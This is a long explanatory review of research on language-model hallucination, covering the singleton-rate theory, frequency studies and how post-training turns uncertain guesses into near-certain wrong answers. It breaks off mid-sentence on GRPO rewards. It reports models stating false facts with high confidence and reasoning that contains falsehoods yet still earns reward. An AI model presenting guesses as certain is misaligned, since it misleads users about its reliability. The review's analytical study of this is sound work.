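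The singletons serve only to estimate how much is missing from the data. The theorem guarantees errors about people whose birthdays never appear in the data, even if the model has memorised every singleton.

Country capitals are at the other extreme. There are only about 200, and nearly all appear many times in the training data. Their singleton rate is close to zero, so the bound allows an error rate of zero, and models do rarely get capitals wrong. The same goes for Einstein's birthday. The birthday of someone whose only public record is an obituary is much more likely to be a singleton or missing from the data.

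Most everyday questions are probably closer to questions about capitals than to questions about birthdays, which would explain why a model can be right in general and wrong on details. The wording of an answer doesn't reveal which kind of question it was, because the model has seen so many sentences of the form "she was born on" followed by a date that it can produce one for anybody. Adding examples of "I don't know" to the training data wouldn't remove the problem, since Theorem 3 already allows for them.

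The theorem explains false statements, but not high internal confidence in them. A calibrated model with no information about a birthday would give each date a probability of about 1/365. Its answers would therefore differ across repeated attempts, as DeepSeek-V3's did, even if each one was worded confidently.

### Limits of the theory

The theorem's least troubling assumption is that the training data contains no errors, because mistakes copied from real text should, if anything, push error rates further above the bound.

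The assumption that facts are independent is more restrictive. A model that has seen one twin's birthday can infer the other's. Kalai and Vempala's earlier bound makes a similar assumption, that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) object in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* that this leaves essentially no room for discoveries, which are also true statements missing from the data. They add a group of statements that the data make plausible but don't settle. If the statements a model proposes from this group have an average chance γ of being true, it should make γ/(1 − γ) discoveries for every false statement it proposes from the group, or one for each at γ = 0.5.

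Uzunoglu and colleagues then trained models on materials science and gene regulation, varying the share of facts that appeared only once. A larger share led to more discoveries. Because they counted discoveries, not hallucinations, the experiment doesn't directly test the birthday bound. But it suggests that removing rare facts from training data to reduce hallucination could also make a model less useful for research.

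The third assumption, calibration, applies to base models, and the evidence for it is partly indirect. OpenAI found that the base version of GPT-4 was well calibrated on a multiple-choice test, but Kalai and Vempala point out that their theory requires calibration over the statements a model generates.

Post-training can also deliberately make a model less calibrated. OpenAI therefore calls hallucinations inevitable only for base models. It gives the trivial example of a system that avoids hallucinating by using a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and outputs "I don't know" whenever neither applies.

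But giving up calibration alone is not enough to prevent hallucination. *Innovation* (Das and Srivastava, 2026) studies a model's innovation rate, the total probability the model gives to statements absent from its training data. Under the earlier assumptions that true statements are rare and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, any model with a positive innovation rate almost certainly hallucinates, whether or not it is calibrated. More training data alone doesn't eliminate this. The model has to stop making new claims, for instance by abstaining.

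This conclusion is narrower than it sounds, because the framework defines truth only by the source of the text. Das and Srivastava explain that, for a model trained on Wikipedia, any statement absent from Wikipedia counts as a hallucination. That would include a correct sum that nobody had written there, so the result has little bearing on facts that a model can work out. It seems about right for birthdays, where the obvious remedy is for the model to abstain from answering, although Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring tests discourages this.

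### Experiments that control how often facts appear

Testing the theory directly requires controlling how often each fact appears in the training data. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, did this first with very simple models that choose each item based only on the one before it. They trained these models on 10,000 film records, each listing two actors, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As the share of facts seen exactly once rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50%.

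Half the singleton rate is less than the bound would require of a calibrated model. The result can still fit the theory, because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose with the singleton rate. Miao and Kearns used the inequality as a guide and did not strictly check it. They say the exact relationship varied considerably with the type of model and the data.

They also fine-tuned four small language models on invented biographies, with singleton rates between 15.5% and 99.8%. Lower rates again led to less hallucination. Then they made the models less calibrated by repeating some of the training examples. In one model, T5-Small, repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training reduced hallucination by roughly 40%. Its accuracy on direct questions held steady, but would have kept improving slowly without the repetition. In two versions of GPT-2, whose design is closer to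 that of current chatbots, late repetition increased hallucination, while early repetition reduced it by 8–10%.

Kalai and colleagues cite this study as largely corroborating their account. It does seem to support the link between singletons and hallucination, but the effect of miscalibration clearly depends on the model and the timing. All the models were tiny by current standards, and the language models learned their facts in fine-tuning, not pretraining. The journal lists two reviewers as "A.K., OpenAI" and "S.S.V., Georgia Institute of Technology". The initials and institutions match those of Kalai and Vempala, so a test by people with no connection to the theory would be valuable.

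### Frequency and accuracy in larger models

Studies of larger models have mostly compared existing models' accuracy with how often facts or names appear in text. *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) summarises the earlier results. Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy was strongly correlated with the number of training documents that mention the relevant person or thing. Mallen and colleagues, who created the PopQA test to compare well-known and obscure subjects, found that models' memory was reliable only for the well-known ones. Sun and colleagues found that accuracy declined from common to rare facts across a range of models.

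*Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) found the same pattern in Pythia-12B and other models whose training data are public, which allowed mentions to be counted directly. The models were more accurate when the data mentioned the subject more often under any name, and also when the data used the particular name in the question more often. A model may therefore do worse just because a question uses a less common name for a familiar person.

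*Memory vs. Context* (2026) tested how models respond when a prompt contradicts something they have memorised, for example by giving London as the capital of Poland. Across 31 models, larger models tended to give the memorised answer more often. Models also tended to give it more often for frequently mentioned subjects, although the effect of frequency varied between models. Repetition thus seems to make a memory harder to override as well as easier to recall.

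These are correlations, and obscure subjects may differ from famous ones in other ways. But experiments that insert facts into training data suggest that repetition itself matters. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes an experiment in which Chang and colleagues added fictional facts during pretraining and tracked the probability the model gave them. A fact's probability rose slightly with each exposure and gradually decayed unless the fact came up again. The paper also describes work in which models could answer questions about a fact only if the pretraining text had stated it in several different ways.

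So a birthday that appears once is also at risk for a reason that isn't part of the theorem. The model gets one small update towards the right date, from one wording, and the rest of training may undo it.

### Why references go wrong even though they are repeated

The theory has more trouble explaining invented references. Authors want people to find their work, so a paper's title usually appears on their web pages, in CVs and indexes, and in other papers' reference lists. Kalai and Vempala conclude that few references should be singletons, apart from very recent ones. If so, the singleton bound doesn't explain why models invent references, though these have been among the most prominent hallucinations.

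This doesn't contradict Theorem 3, which sets only a minimum, so there can be other causes. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the model itself may be inadequate. Theorem 1 also covers this case, because a poor model makes a poor classifier. Their example is a type of model from the 1980s that predicted each word from the previous two. Such a model can't tell whether "completely out of" should continue with "her mind" or "his mind", because the "she" or "he" comes too early. On an even mix of the two sentences, it errs at least half the time, however often they appear in the training data. Letter counting is a modern example, since models process tokens, not individual letters.

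For references, the limit may be how much a model can store. Smith and colleagues asked 38 models for ten references on each of 24 topics, which ranged from broad fields with millions of publications to narrow ones with fewer than 50. An automated system compared the roughly 8,900 references with scholarly databases and scored each from 0 to 1, adding credit for a matching title, identifier, author list, year or venue and subtracting it for contradictions.

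The main analysis used 16 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it has learned. Smith and colleagues fitted the formula

quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ),

where P is the number of parameters, S is the number of publications on the topic, σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and α, β and γ are fitted constants. Model size and topic frequency together explained 60% of the variation in quality, and between 74% and 94% within individual model families. In a simpler straight-line fit, a tenfold increase in the size of Meta's Llama models added about 0.22 to the score. Across families, a tenfold increase in publications added about 0.08.

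Their proposed explanation is that a model stores more facts than it has separate dimensions for, so the facts overlap and interfere with one another. A fact must be strong enough to stand out from this interference. Repetition strengthens the fact, and larger models have less interference. If so, a small model could fail to recall a reference that appeared dozens of times in its training data.

Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their data fit this explanation without proving it. They counted publications per topic, not how often each reference appeared in the training data, and a topic with more publications also has more references to remember. But the strong effect of size is expected if capacity is the problem. It also supports letting the model consult a database of facts, a remedy Kalai and Vempala mention, which can help even if the database contains only facts from the training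 data.

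## GPT-4 and five open models: confidence before and after post-training

A calibrated base model with no information about a person's birthday gives each date a small probability, so its low confidence shows that it is guessing. Post-training can remove this warning. The best-known early evidence is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which uses part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, to compare GPT-4 before and after post-training.

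Each question has four options, A to D. OpenAI recorded the probability GPT-4 gave each letter, grouped the options by that probability, and plotted the share of correct options in each group. The base model's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.007, which is close to perfect, and it rose to 0.074 after post-training.

This figure probably understates how overconfident the model was in its top answers, because it covers all four options. Suppose a model gives its top answer a probability of 0.95 but is right only 80% of the time, a gap of 0.15. The other three options have a combined probability of 0.05, but one of them is right 20% of the time, so their average gap is 0.05. If every option counts equally, the ECE is 0.075, almost the same as GPT-4's.

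Post-training made GPT-4's probabilities a worse guide to whether its answers were right, but it doesn't seem to have made the model less knowledgeable. OpenAI found that the base and post-trained versions did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions, and that RLHF greatly improved the model's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions.

OpenAI withheld the details of its training method, so the plots can't show which stage reduced calibration. Outsiders also can't easily repeat the comparison on today's leading chatbots, because it requires the base model, which their developers rarely release. Researchers have mostly used smaller models whose base and post-trained versions are both available.

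### Five pairs of open models

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared five base models of 7 to 14 billion parameters with their post-trained "instruct" versions. They used 22,267 questions: 12,509 from PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects, and 9,758 from TriviaQA, a collection of questions written by trivia enthusiasts. Each model had to reply with only a name or other short answer. They measured confidence as the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, as Tao and colleagues did, and counted a wrong answer with a confidence of 0.95 or more as a high-confidence error.

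The main comparison gave these results. The third column follows from the study's counts of right and wrong answers.

| Model | High-confidence errors, base → post-trained | Share of high-confidence answers that were wrong | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 → 1,366 (14.1 times) | 3.9% → 24.8% | 0.097 → 0.378 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 → 1,768 (35.4 times) | 2.6% → 25.6% | 0.042 → 0.400 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38 → 596 (15.7 times) | 2.6% → 10.7% | 0.018 → 0.262 |
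| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 → 560 (10.0 times) | 3.2% → 10.5% | 0.017 → 0.264 |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 → 2,061 (19.8 times) | 3.7% → 23.5% | 0.066 → 0.371 |

The error counts alone make the problem look worse than it is, because post-training also produced many more correct answers with high confidence. For Qwen3-8B, these rose from 1,885 to 5,140. A model that is confident more often will make more high-confidence errors even if it is perfectly calibrated. The share of high-confidence answers that are wrong is a fairer test. At a confidence of 0.95 or more, a calibrated model should be wrong at most 5% of the time. All five base models meet this standard, but none of the post-trained models do.

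The errors are usually plausible. The post-trained Mistral-7B named Guillermo del Toro as the director of *Star Wars* with 0.992 confidence. Qwen3-8B gave Saskatoon as the capital of Saskatchewan with 0.987 confidence. Saskatoon is the province's largest city, but the capital is Regina. Two annotators checked 500 of the high-confidence errors and confirmed that 98.6% were real mistakes, so faulty scoring explains very few of these errors.

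Many of the errors also recur. Huang and colleagues took 1,000 of them from Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B and sampled ten new answers to each question, with some randomness in word choice. In Mistral-7B, 68.4% of the errors recurred, and in Qwen3-8B, 72.3% did. Some recurrence is inevitable because the study selected high-probability answers. For example, a three-token answer with a confidence of 0.95 has a total probability of about 0.86.

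Repeated errors matter because a common way to detect guesses is to ask the same question several times and distrust answers that change. This check would have flagged DeepSeek-V3's answers about Kalai's birthday, since it gave three different dates. But among the high-confidence answers of the post-trained Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B, the check was barely better than chance at separating correct answers from incorrect ones, with AUROCs of 0.535 and 0.516, respectively.

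### How a guess becomes nearly certain

Before choosing a token, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities. If only two answers are possible, the probability of the higher-scoring one is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−m),

where m is the margin, the difference between the two scores. Suppose the model scores Saskatoon 0.4 points above Regina. Saskatoon's probability is then 60%, which is a fairly open admission of doubt. At a margin of 3 it is 95%, and at 4 it is 98%. The model can thus go from doubtful to nearly certain without learning anything about Saskatchewan.

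SFT starts this process by narrowing the range of likely outputs. A base model might follow a question with an answer, a comment or another question, in many wordings. Each SFT example shows only one continuation, and the loss falls as probability moves to it from the others. This can narrow the range of answers as well as wordings.

Preference training then widens the margin between the preferred and rejected answers. Its push on the margin fades at a different rate than SFT's. With only two possible answers, SFT pushes the margin up with a strength of 1 − p, where p is the probability of the example answer. This strength falls from 0.5 when p is 50% to 0.05 when p is 95%.

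DPO's loss for a pair of answers is −log σ(βΔ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) and Δ is the amount by which training has raised the log-odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one. The size of the loss's gradient with respect to Δ is proportional to σ(−βΔ). If the answers start out equally likely and β is 0.1, a common setting, σ(−βΔ) falls only from 0.5 to 0.43 by the time the preferred answer reaches 95%. The gradient is then still about 85% of its original size, even though the model is already nearly certain.

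Huang and colleagues prove that this push persists at every finite margin, assuming that the same answer always wins. If raters sometimes disagree, the best margin is finite but can still be very large. Suppose four out of five raters prefer one answer. A model that imitated the raters' choices would give that answer a probability of 80%. With β at 0.1, the RLHF optimum would instead multiply the answer's odds by 4¹⁰, or about a million. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) also describe reinforcement learning as concentrating probability on the most preferred answers instead of matching how often each one occurs. Raters' preference for assured answers can worsen the problem by helping confident guesses win comparisons.

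However, the proof covers only the answers that DPO trains on, and almost none of the test questions appeared in the preference data in the study's own DPO experiments. The proof therefore doesn't establish whether the sharpening spreads to other questions, which has to be measured.

For this, Huang and colleagues used Tülu 3, an open model based on Llama-3.1-8B, whose developers published a version after each stage of training:

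| Stage | High-confidence errors | Share of high-confidence answers that were wrong | Margin at the first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63 | 4% | 1.26 |
| After SFT | 258 | 8% | 1.47 |
| After DPO | 621 | 12% | 1.78 |
| After outcome-based RL | 852 | 13% | 2.02 |

The study also measured entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability over more tokens. At the first token of the answer, the base model's entropy equaled that of an even choice among about 38 tokens. This fell to 17 after SFT, 9 after DPO and 7 after outcome-based RL. Each stage lowered entropy, including the last, which rewards correct final answers rather than human approval.

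Results for a second model, Zephyr, are harder to interpret. Its high-confidence errors fell from 186 to 13 after SFT, then rose to 655 after DPO. The drop after SFT probably came from longer answers. The SFT version often answered in full sentences, and ordinary variation in words such as "the" and "official" lowered its average token probability. When Huang and colleagues reduced the confidence threshold from 0.95 to 0.80, the SFT version had more high-confidence errors than the base version (1,473 versus 1,341).

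### What happens in the last layers

Mistral-7B processes text through a series of 32 layers. Huang and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer, as if processing had stopped there. The margin between the top two tokens stayed near zero up to about layer 26, then grew to more than 4 within a few layers.

They conclude that overconfidence emerges in the late layers. But confidence developed the same way across the layers in correct high-confidence answers and in the base model's few high-confidence errors. The study looked only at answers with a final confidence of at least 0.95, so all of them had to develop a large margin somewhere. The finding describes how Mistral-7B becomes confident but doesn't identify what makes an answer wrong.

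The logit lens can also miss information that an earlier layer holds in a different form. After ten passes of DPO, a simple classifier could still distinguish correct from incorrect high-confidence answers fairly well from layer 16 (AUROC 0.77) and layer 24 (0.79). The middle layers carried some information about correctness that the final probability didn't reflect.

That doesn't mean the model had learned the right answer. For high-confidence errors on PopQA, the first token of the correct answer had a median rank of 42 among Mistral-7B's candidates and 16 among Qwen3-8B's. On TriviaQA, where the subjects are better known, the ranks were 6 and 5. For obscure subjects, the model probably hadn't learned the answer in pretraining, and post-training made its guess look certain.

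### A ceiling on the margin

If DPO never stops pushing, an obvious remedy is to make it stop. Huang and colleagues replaced βΔ in the loss with whichever is smaller, βΔ or the ceiling

M = M₀ · e^(−γH / ln V).

Here H is the entropy of the original model's distribution over the first token, V is the size of its vocabulary, and M₀ and γ are constants. With M₀ = 3.8 and γ = 1, the ceiling is 3.8 if the original model put all its probability on one token and 1.4 if it spread its probability evenly over the vocabulary. Once a pair of answers reaches its ceiling, it no longer affects training. The method therefore allows less sharpening where the original model's probabilities were more spread out.

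In the main test, Huang and colleagues further trained the instruct version of Mistral-7B on 3,000 preference pairs. The model made 1,615 high-confidence errors before this training. After eight passes through the data, it made 2,409 when trained with standard DPO and 1,559, or 35.3% fewer, when trained with the ceiling.

This was a stress test, and the ceiling's advantage was much smaller under lighter training. After one pass, the counts were 1,630 without the ceiling and 1,591 with it, a difference of 2.4%. By the eighth pass, standard DPO had also reduced accuracy from 47.6% to 43.8%, so a careful developer would probably have stopped earlier. Training with the ceiling left only 56 fewer errors than before this extra training, so the ceiling mostly prevents new high-confidence errors rather than removing existing ones. Even with the ceiling, ECE rose from 0.279 after one pass to 0.363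 after ten.

The ceiling did not help Qwen3-8B, because standard DPO did not widen that model's margins much. Yet Qwen3-8B had the largest increase in errors in the main comparison, so something other than runaway preference training may have caused that increase.

### How reliable are the study's numbers?

The study's figures are inconsistent. In the main comparison of five pairs, Qwen3-8B's high-confidence errors rise from 50 to 1,768. In a separate comparison of prompt formats, with three pairs and the same 22,267 questions, they rise tenfold, from 92 to 924. The model with the 35.4-fold increase in that comparison is Llama-3-8B, which goes from 18 errors to 637. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B has 38 errors in the main comparison, 23 in a breakdown by dataset, and 63 in the stage-by-stage results.

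All these versions show a large increase, but the ratios are unstable, partly because the base counts are small. The study's claim of a 10- to 35-fold rise is best read as "many times more".

The accuracy figures conflict more seriously and can't be results of the same test. In the main comparison, all five post-trained models are less accurate than their base models, but in the breakdown by dataset, every post-trained model is more accurate. Qwen3-8B, for example, falls from 45.9% to 37.9% in the main comparison, but rises from 34.2% to 43.8% on PopQA and from 50.2% to 61.1% on TriviaQA.

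If the main comparison is right, prompting and scoring may explain part of the drop in accuracy. The base models saw two worked examples before each question, while the post-trained models received only an instruction to answer with the name. A program then searched the output for an accepted name and may have rejected some correct answers written in an unexpected form. The human check covered only high-confidence errors, so it doesn't rule this out.

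The choice of figures also affects how bad the overconfidence looks. In the main comparison, 26% of the post-trained Qwen3-8B's high-confidence answers are wrong, but in the breakdown by dataset only about 8% are. Even 8% is more than a calibrated model should get wrong at that level of confidence.

To test whether training or the chat format caused the increase, Huang and colleagues also gave the post-trained models bare questions without chat markers. High-confidence errors fell from 1,630 to 864 in Mistral-7B, from 924 to 378 in Qwen3-8B and from 637 to 108 in Llama-3-8B, but these counts were still 4 to 14 times those of the base models. Removing the chat format eliminated about 49% of the increase in Mistral-7B, 66% in Qwen3-8B and 85% in Llama-3-8B. Huang and colleagues attribute most of the increase to changes in the models' weights, but their figures support this only for Mistral-7B,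 and only narrowly. The bare prompt also lacked the worked examples given to the base models, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of training.

The open models are also small compared with the leading systems of 2026. Qwen3-14B made more high-confidence errors than Qwen3-8B in the main comparison, so there is no sign that size solves the problem. But the range of sizes tested is too narrow to predict what happens in much larger models. GPT-4's plots suggest that large models can lose calibration too, though they use a different measure.

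### Which stage does the damage?

Other studies of open models disagree about the effect of each stage. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) examined models trained to reason before answering. It asked each TriviaQA question ten times and measured a model's confidence in an answer by how often the model gave it. GLM-Z1-32B, which had both SFT and reinforcement learning, had an ECE of 0.12, lower than its base model's 0.146. ECE was higher than the base model's in DeepMath-Zero, which had only reinforcement learning (0.156, up by 0.042), and in Qwen3-14B, which had only SFT (0.183, up by 0.073).

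Only one or two models represent each type of training, so the differences may have other causes. Still, GLM-Z1-32B is evidence that post-training doesn't always harm calibration. Qwen3-14B's ECE also rose by far less than the 0.305 in Huang and colleagues' main comparison, but the two studies measured confidence in different ways, and Huang and colleagues asked for an immediate answer. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* classes Qwen3-14B as trained only by SFT, so the model's overconfidence may not come from preference training.

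*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports the opposite result for SFT. On Qwen3-4B-Instruct, SFT produced well-calibrated confidence, while DPO and reinforcement learning made calibration worse. The conflict with the Tülu results may come from the training data. SFT uses the same loss as pretraining, which rewards accurate probabilities on examples like those in the training data. *Know When You're Wrong* trained on answers from specific tasks such as TriviaQA, whereas Tülu's SFT data were a broad mixture.

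Its DPO experiment was also unusual because the rejected answer for TriviaQA was always an empty response. The model was therefore trained to prefer the right answer to no answer, but never to prefer it to a wrong one, which seems a poor way to teach it when to be less confident.

### Asking the model how sure it is

A model can also express its confidence by stating a number. Tian and colleagues tested whether this works better than token probabilities for RLHF-trained models. They used ChatGPT, GPT-4, two versions of Claude and Llama-2-70B-Chat on three sets of questions: 1,000 from TriviaQA, 1,000 from the science test SciQ and all 817 from TruthfulQA. Token probabilities were not available for many of these models, so the researchers sampled ten answers to each question and treated the share of the most common answer as its probability. They compared this with the probability the model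 stated when asked for its best guess and the chance that the guess was right.

On TriviaQA, GPT-4's ECE was 0.078 with sampled probabilities and 0.024 with stated ones, while ChatGPT's was 0.140 and 0.068. Asking for several guesses, each with a probability, often lowered ECE further. On SciQ, GPT-4's ECE was 0.201 when it stated one guess and 0.056 when it stated four. This may be because listing alternatives makes the first guess look less certain. People also become less overconfident when they consider other answers.

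Claude 1 was an exception on SciQ, where its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.265, against 0.216 for its sampled probabilities. These models also remained overconfident about misconceptions even when they stated their confidence as a number. On TruthfulQA, GPT-4's ECE was 0.350 with one guess and 0.198 with four.

On TriviaQA, stated confidence had lower calibration error than sampled probabilities but was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, slightly for GPT-4 and clearly for Llama-2. Tian and colleagues tested this separation by measuring how accurate a model is when it answers only the questions it is most confident about, averaged over different cut-offs. GPT-4 scored 0.937 with stated confidence and 0.950 with sampled probabilities, and Llama-2 scored 0.793 and 0.865.

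These results are compatible with *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, which found that RLHF leads models to overstate their confidence in words. A model's stated confidence can be less well calibrated after RLHF than before, yet still better calibrated than its token probabilities after RLHF.

It may also be possible to repair the probabilities without retraining the model. If post-training multiplied every margin by the same factor, dividing by that factor would restore the original probabilities. Tian and colleagues tried this kind of correction, called temperature scaling, but it reduced the ECE of GPT-4's sampled probabilities on SciQ only from 0.219 to 0.165. Those probabilities were crude estimates from ten samples. If an answer appeared all ten times, its estimated probability was 1, which temperature scaling can't lower. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator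 for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) instead uses the base model to adjust the post-trained model's confidence. It warns that better calibration may lead users to trust answers that are still wrong.

### Why abstaining is different

A model can lose calibration without making fewer errors, so the GPT-4 plots alone don't show that post-training reduced hallucination. Kalai and Vempala see the plots as consistent with such a reduction, accompanied by a loss of calibration. According to the bound on birthday errors, a model can stop making false statements only by departing from the base model's calibration.

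The model that had learned 500 of 1,000 birthdays could avoid errors by mentioning only those 500 people, which would raise δ, the theory's measure of miscalibration, to 0.5. Post-training could instead concentrate the probability for each of the other 500 people on a single date. Those statements would receive half of the model's total probability, although hardly any of them occur in the source text, so δ would again rise to almost 0.5. But nearly all the chosen dates would be wrong, so about half the model's statements would still be false, and it would now repeat the same wrong date for any given person with near certainty. A large δ therefore allows a model to make fewer errors but doesn't ensure that it will.

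A model can decline some questions without being overconfident in the answers it gives. If it answers 60 out of 100 questions with a confidence of 0.95, gets 57 right and declines the rest, its confidence matches its accuracy on the questions it answered. A post-trained model can also decline often, as OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini did when it abstained on 52% of SimpleQA questions.

Sharpening makes abstention harder, because low probability is the obvious signal that a model should decline. If a system answered only when its confidence was at least 0.95, then by the main comparison's counts, the base Qwen3-8B would answer 1,935 questions and get 50 wrong, while the post-trained version would answer 6,908 and get 1,768 wrong. A stricter threshold only partly helps the post-trained model. When Huang and colleagues discarded the least confident 30% of its high-confidence answers, accuracy rose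 from 73.8% to 82.0%.

Instructing the models to answer "I do not know" unless completely confident eliminated about 75% of Qwen3-8B's high-confidence errors in a balanced test of right and wrong answers, but it also eliminated 35% of the model's correct answers. Mistral-7B lost only 3% of its correct answers, but the instruction eliminated only 8% of its errors.

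## OpenAI's o3 and two training experiments: learning to state facts the model does not know

Post-training can also change how many questions a model tries to answer. In April 2025, OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, two reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. In the system card for these models, OpenAI (2025) compared them with o1, an earlier reasoning model, on PersonQA, a test of publicly available facts about people:

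| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% |

OpenAI had expected o4-mini to do worse, because smaller models have less knowledge of the world. The result for o3 is stranger, since it gave more correct answers than o1 but hallucinated twice as often. OpenAI attributes this to o3 making more claims overall, and so getting more right and more wrong, but says more research is needed to understand the cause.

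The figures fit this explanation if both columns are shares of all the questions, which the system card doesn't make clear. In that case, o1 left 37% of the questions unanswered and o3 left 8%. For every 100 questions, o3 gave 12 more correct answers and 17 more wrong ones than o1. It was right on about 64% of the questions it answered, compared with 75% for o1.

Outsiders can't check this, because PersonQA is an internal test. As far as the blogger Simon Willison (2025) could tell, OpenAI had shared no further details of it, and he wasn't sure the result deserved dozens of headlines. The difference was smaller on the public SimpleQA test, with hallucination rates of 51% for o3 and 44% for o1. The later gpt-5-thinking-mini gave far fewer wrong answers on SimpleQA than o4-mini, so the rate did not keep rising with every new model.

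### Imitating answers the model could not have known

An older argument predicts that training can teach a model to answer questions it should decline. In an April 2023 talk, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman argued that imitating example answers is not enough to prevent hallucination. In an essay from the same month, *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Goldberg also asked why reinforcement learning should work better than learning from examples.

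Suppose a contractor writing an SFT example looks up an obscure chemist's birthday and includes the date. If the model learned that birthday in pretraining, the example trains it to state a fact it has learned. If it didn't, the loss still pushes it to produce an exact date. The model may eventually memorise this date, but it also learns to give dates for other chemists when it has no information about their birthdays.

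A contractor can also make the opposite mistake. If the contractor writes "I don't know" in reply to a question the model could have answered, the model is trained to withhold knowledge. To avoid both mistakes, the contractor would have to know what the model knows.

Reinforcement learning can in principle get around this, because the model writes its own answers and is rewarded based on how they turn out. If wrong answers are penalized enough, the model can learn to abstain when it is unsure. But this only works if the reward scores answers correctly. The Decoder, a news site, reported that OpenAI still faced two obstacles: its reward model learned from rankings, which don't show how much better or more correct an answer is, and raters sometimes lacked the information to verify a statement.

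### Sorting facts into known and unknown

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the part of the argument about SFT. They fine-tuned PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized base model from Google, on short factual questions from the Wikidata database.

First they had to find out which facts the model already knew. They put each question to it in ten prompts, each with four randomly chosen worked examples. From each prompt they took one answer made up of the most probable token at every step, and 16 more with some randomness in word choice. That gave 170 answers per question, which they used to sort the facts into four categories:

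| Category | Criterion | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Most probable answer right with every prompt | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
| Maybe known | Most probable answer right with some prompts | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) |
| Weakly known | Only randomly sampled answers ever right | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) |
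| Unknown | No answer right | 36% | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) |

A model that fails 170 times might still have some trace of the fact. But the "unknown" category seems sound, because even after fine-tuning, the models answered at most 3.2% of the unknown test questions correctly.

Gekhman and colleagues then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. They trained the model on each set for 50 passes, by which point it reproduced every training answer. None of the test questions appeared in these sets, so the model had to answer them from what it had learned in pretraining.

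### What learning new facts did to old ones

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Its accuracy on new questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes, when it had learned most of the known examples but only a small fraction of the unknown ones. Up to that point the unknown examples did almost no harm, since removing them hardly changed the results.

The harm came later, as the model memorised the rest. Gekhman and colleagues summarised it with a straight-line fit:

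accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 · K − 8.3 · U,

where K is the number of known examples the model has learned, divided by the size of the training set, and U is the same for unknown examples. Each further tenth of the training set that the model learned as unknown facts went with a drop of about 0.8 percentage points. The formula explained 86% of the variation in accuracy.

The damage was greatest when every training example was unknown. When training stopped early, this version of the model got 95.6% of the highly known test questions right. After 50 passes it got 55.8%, although the base model had produced these facts with every prompt. Training on questions such as where a place is located also lowered accuracy on other kinds of question, such as who founded an organisation, though by less than half as much.

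Gekhman and colleagues take this spread as a sign that the model learned to produce answers without a basis in its knowledge. Their main result shows only that the model became less accurate on facts it used to get right, which forgetting or interference between facts could also cause. The model answered every question throughout, so its accuracy can't show whether it had become more likely to guess. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a finding by Sun and colleagues that is consistent with interference. After a model learns a new fact, the probability of that fact's answer rises even in unrelated contexts.

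A smaller experiment bears more directly on Schulman's argument. Gekhman and colleagues took a training set that was half known and half unknown to the model, and replaced the answers to the unknown questions with "I don't know". Trained on the original answers, the model got at best 43% of the test questions right and the other 57% wrong. Trained with the replacements, it answered 58.7% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right. Correct answers therefore fell from 43% to about 36% of all replies, and false answers fell from 57% to about 22%.

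The benefit also lasted. After 50 passes, the model trained on the original answers had fallen to 38.8% accuracy, while the model trained to abstain was still right on 61.8% of the questions it answered. Kang and colleagues similarly found that a fine-tuned model's replies to unfamiliar questions resemble the replies to unfamiliar questions in its training examples. If those examples gave specific facts, the model does too.

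The experiment used only one model, because sorting the facts took more than 15 million answers. It also covered only short questions, and its longest runs continued well past peak accuracy. A developer who stops training early would avoid most of the damage, but this is harder when different tasks peak at different times. Developers can also leave out facts the model does not know. Gekhman and colleagues report that the developers of Meta's Llama 3 kept their fine-tuning examples in line with what the model had learned in pretraining.

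Training on maybe-known facts worked better than training only on highly known ones, with an accuracy of 43.6% against 40.5%. Most of the difference came from test questions that the base model got right only some of the time. SFT can therefore make existing knowledge easier to use, even though it is a poor way to add new knowledge.

### How a false statement earns a reward

In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own output, so contractors can't introduce facts the model doesn't know. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) argue in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* that the model can still introduce falsehoods through its own reasoning.

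Their example is a question whose answer is Mount Everest. In its reasoning, the model generates the statements that Everest is in Arizona and is 3,000 metres tall. It then retracts both and answers "Mount Everest". A program checks only this final answer against the key, so the whole attempt, called a rollout, earns a reward of 1.

The training algorithm, GRPO, then compares the rollout with others for the same question. It computes an advantage,

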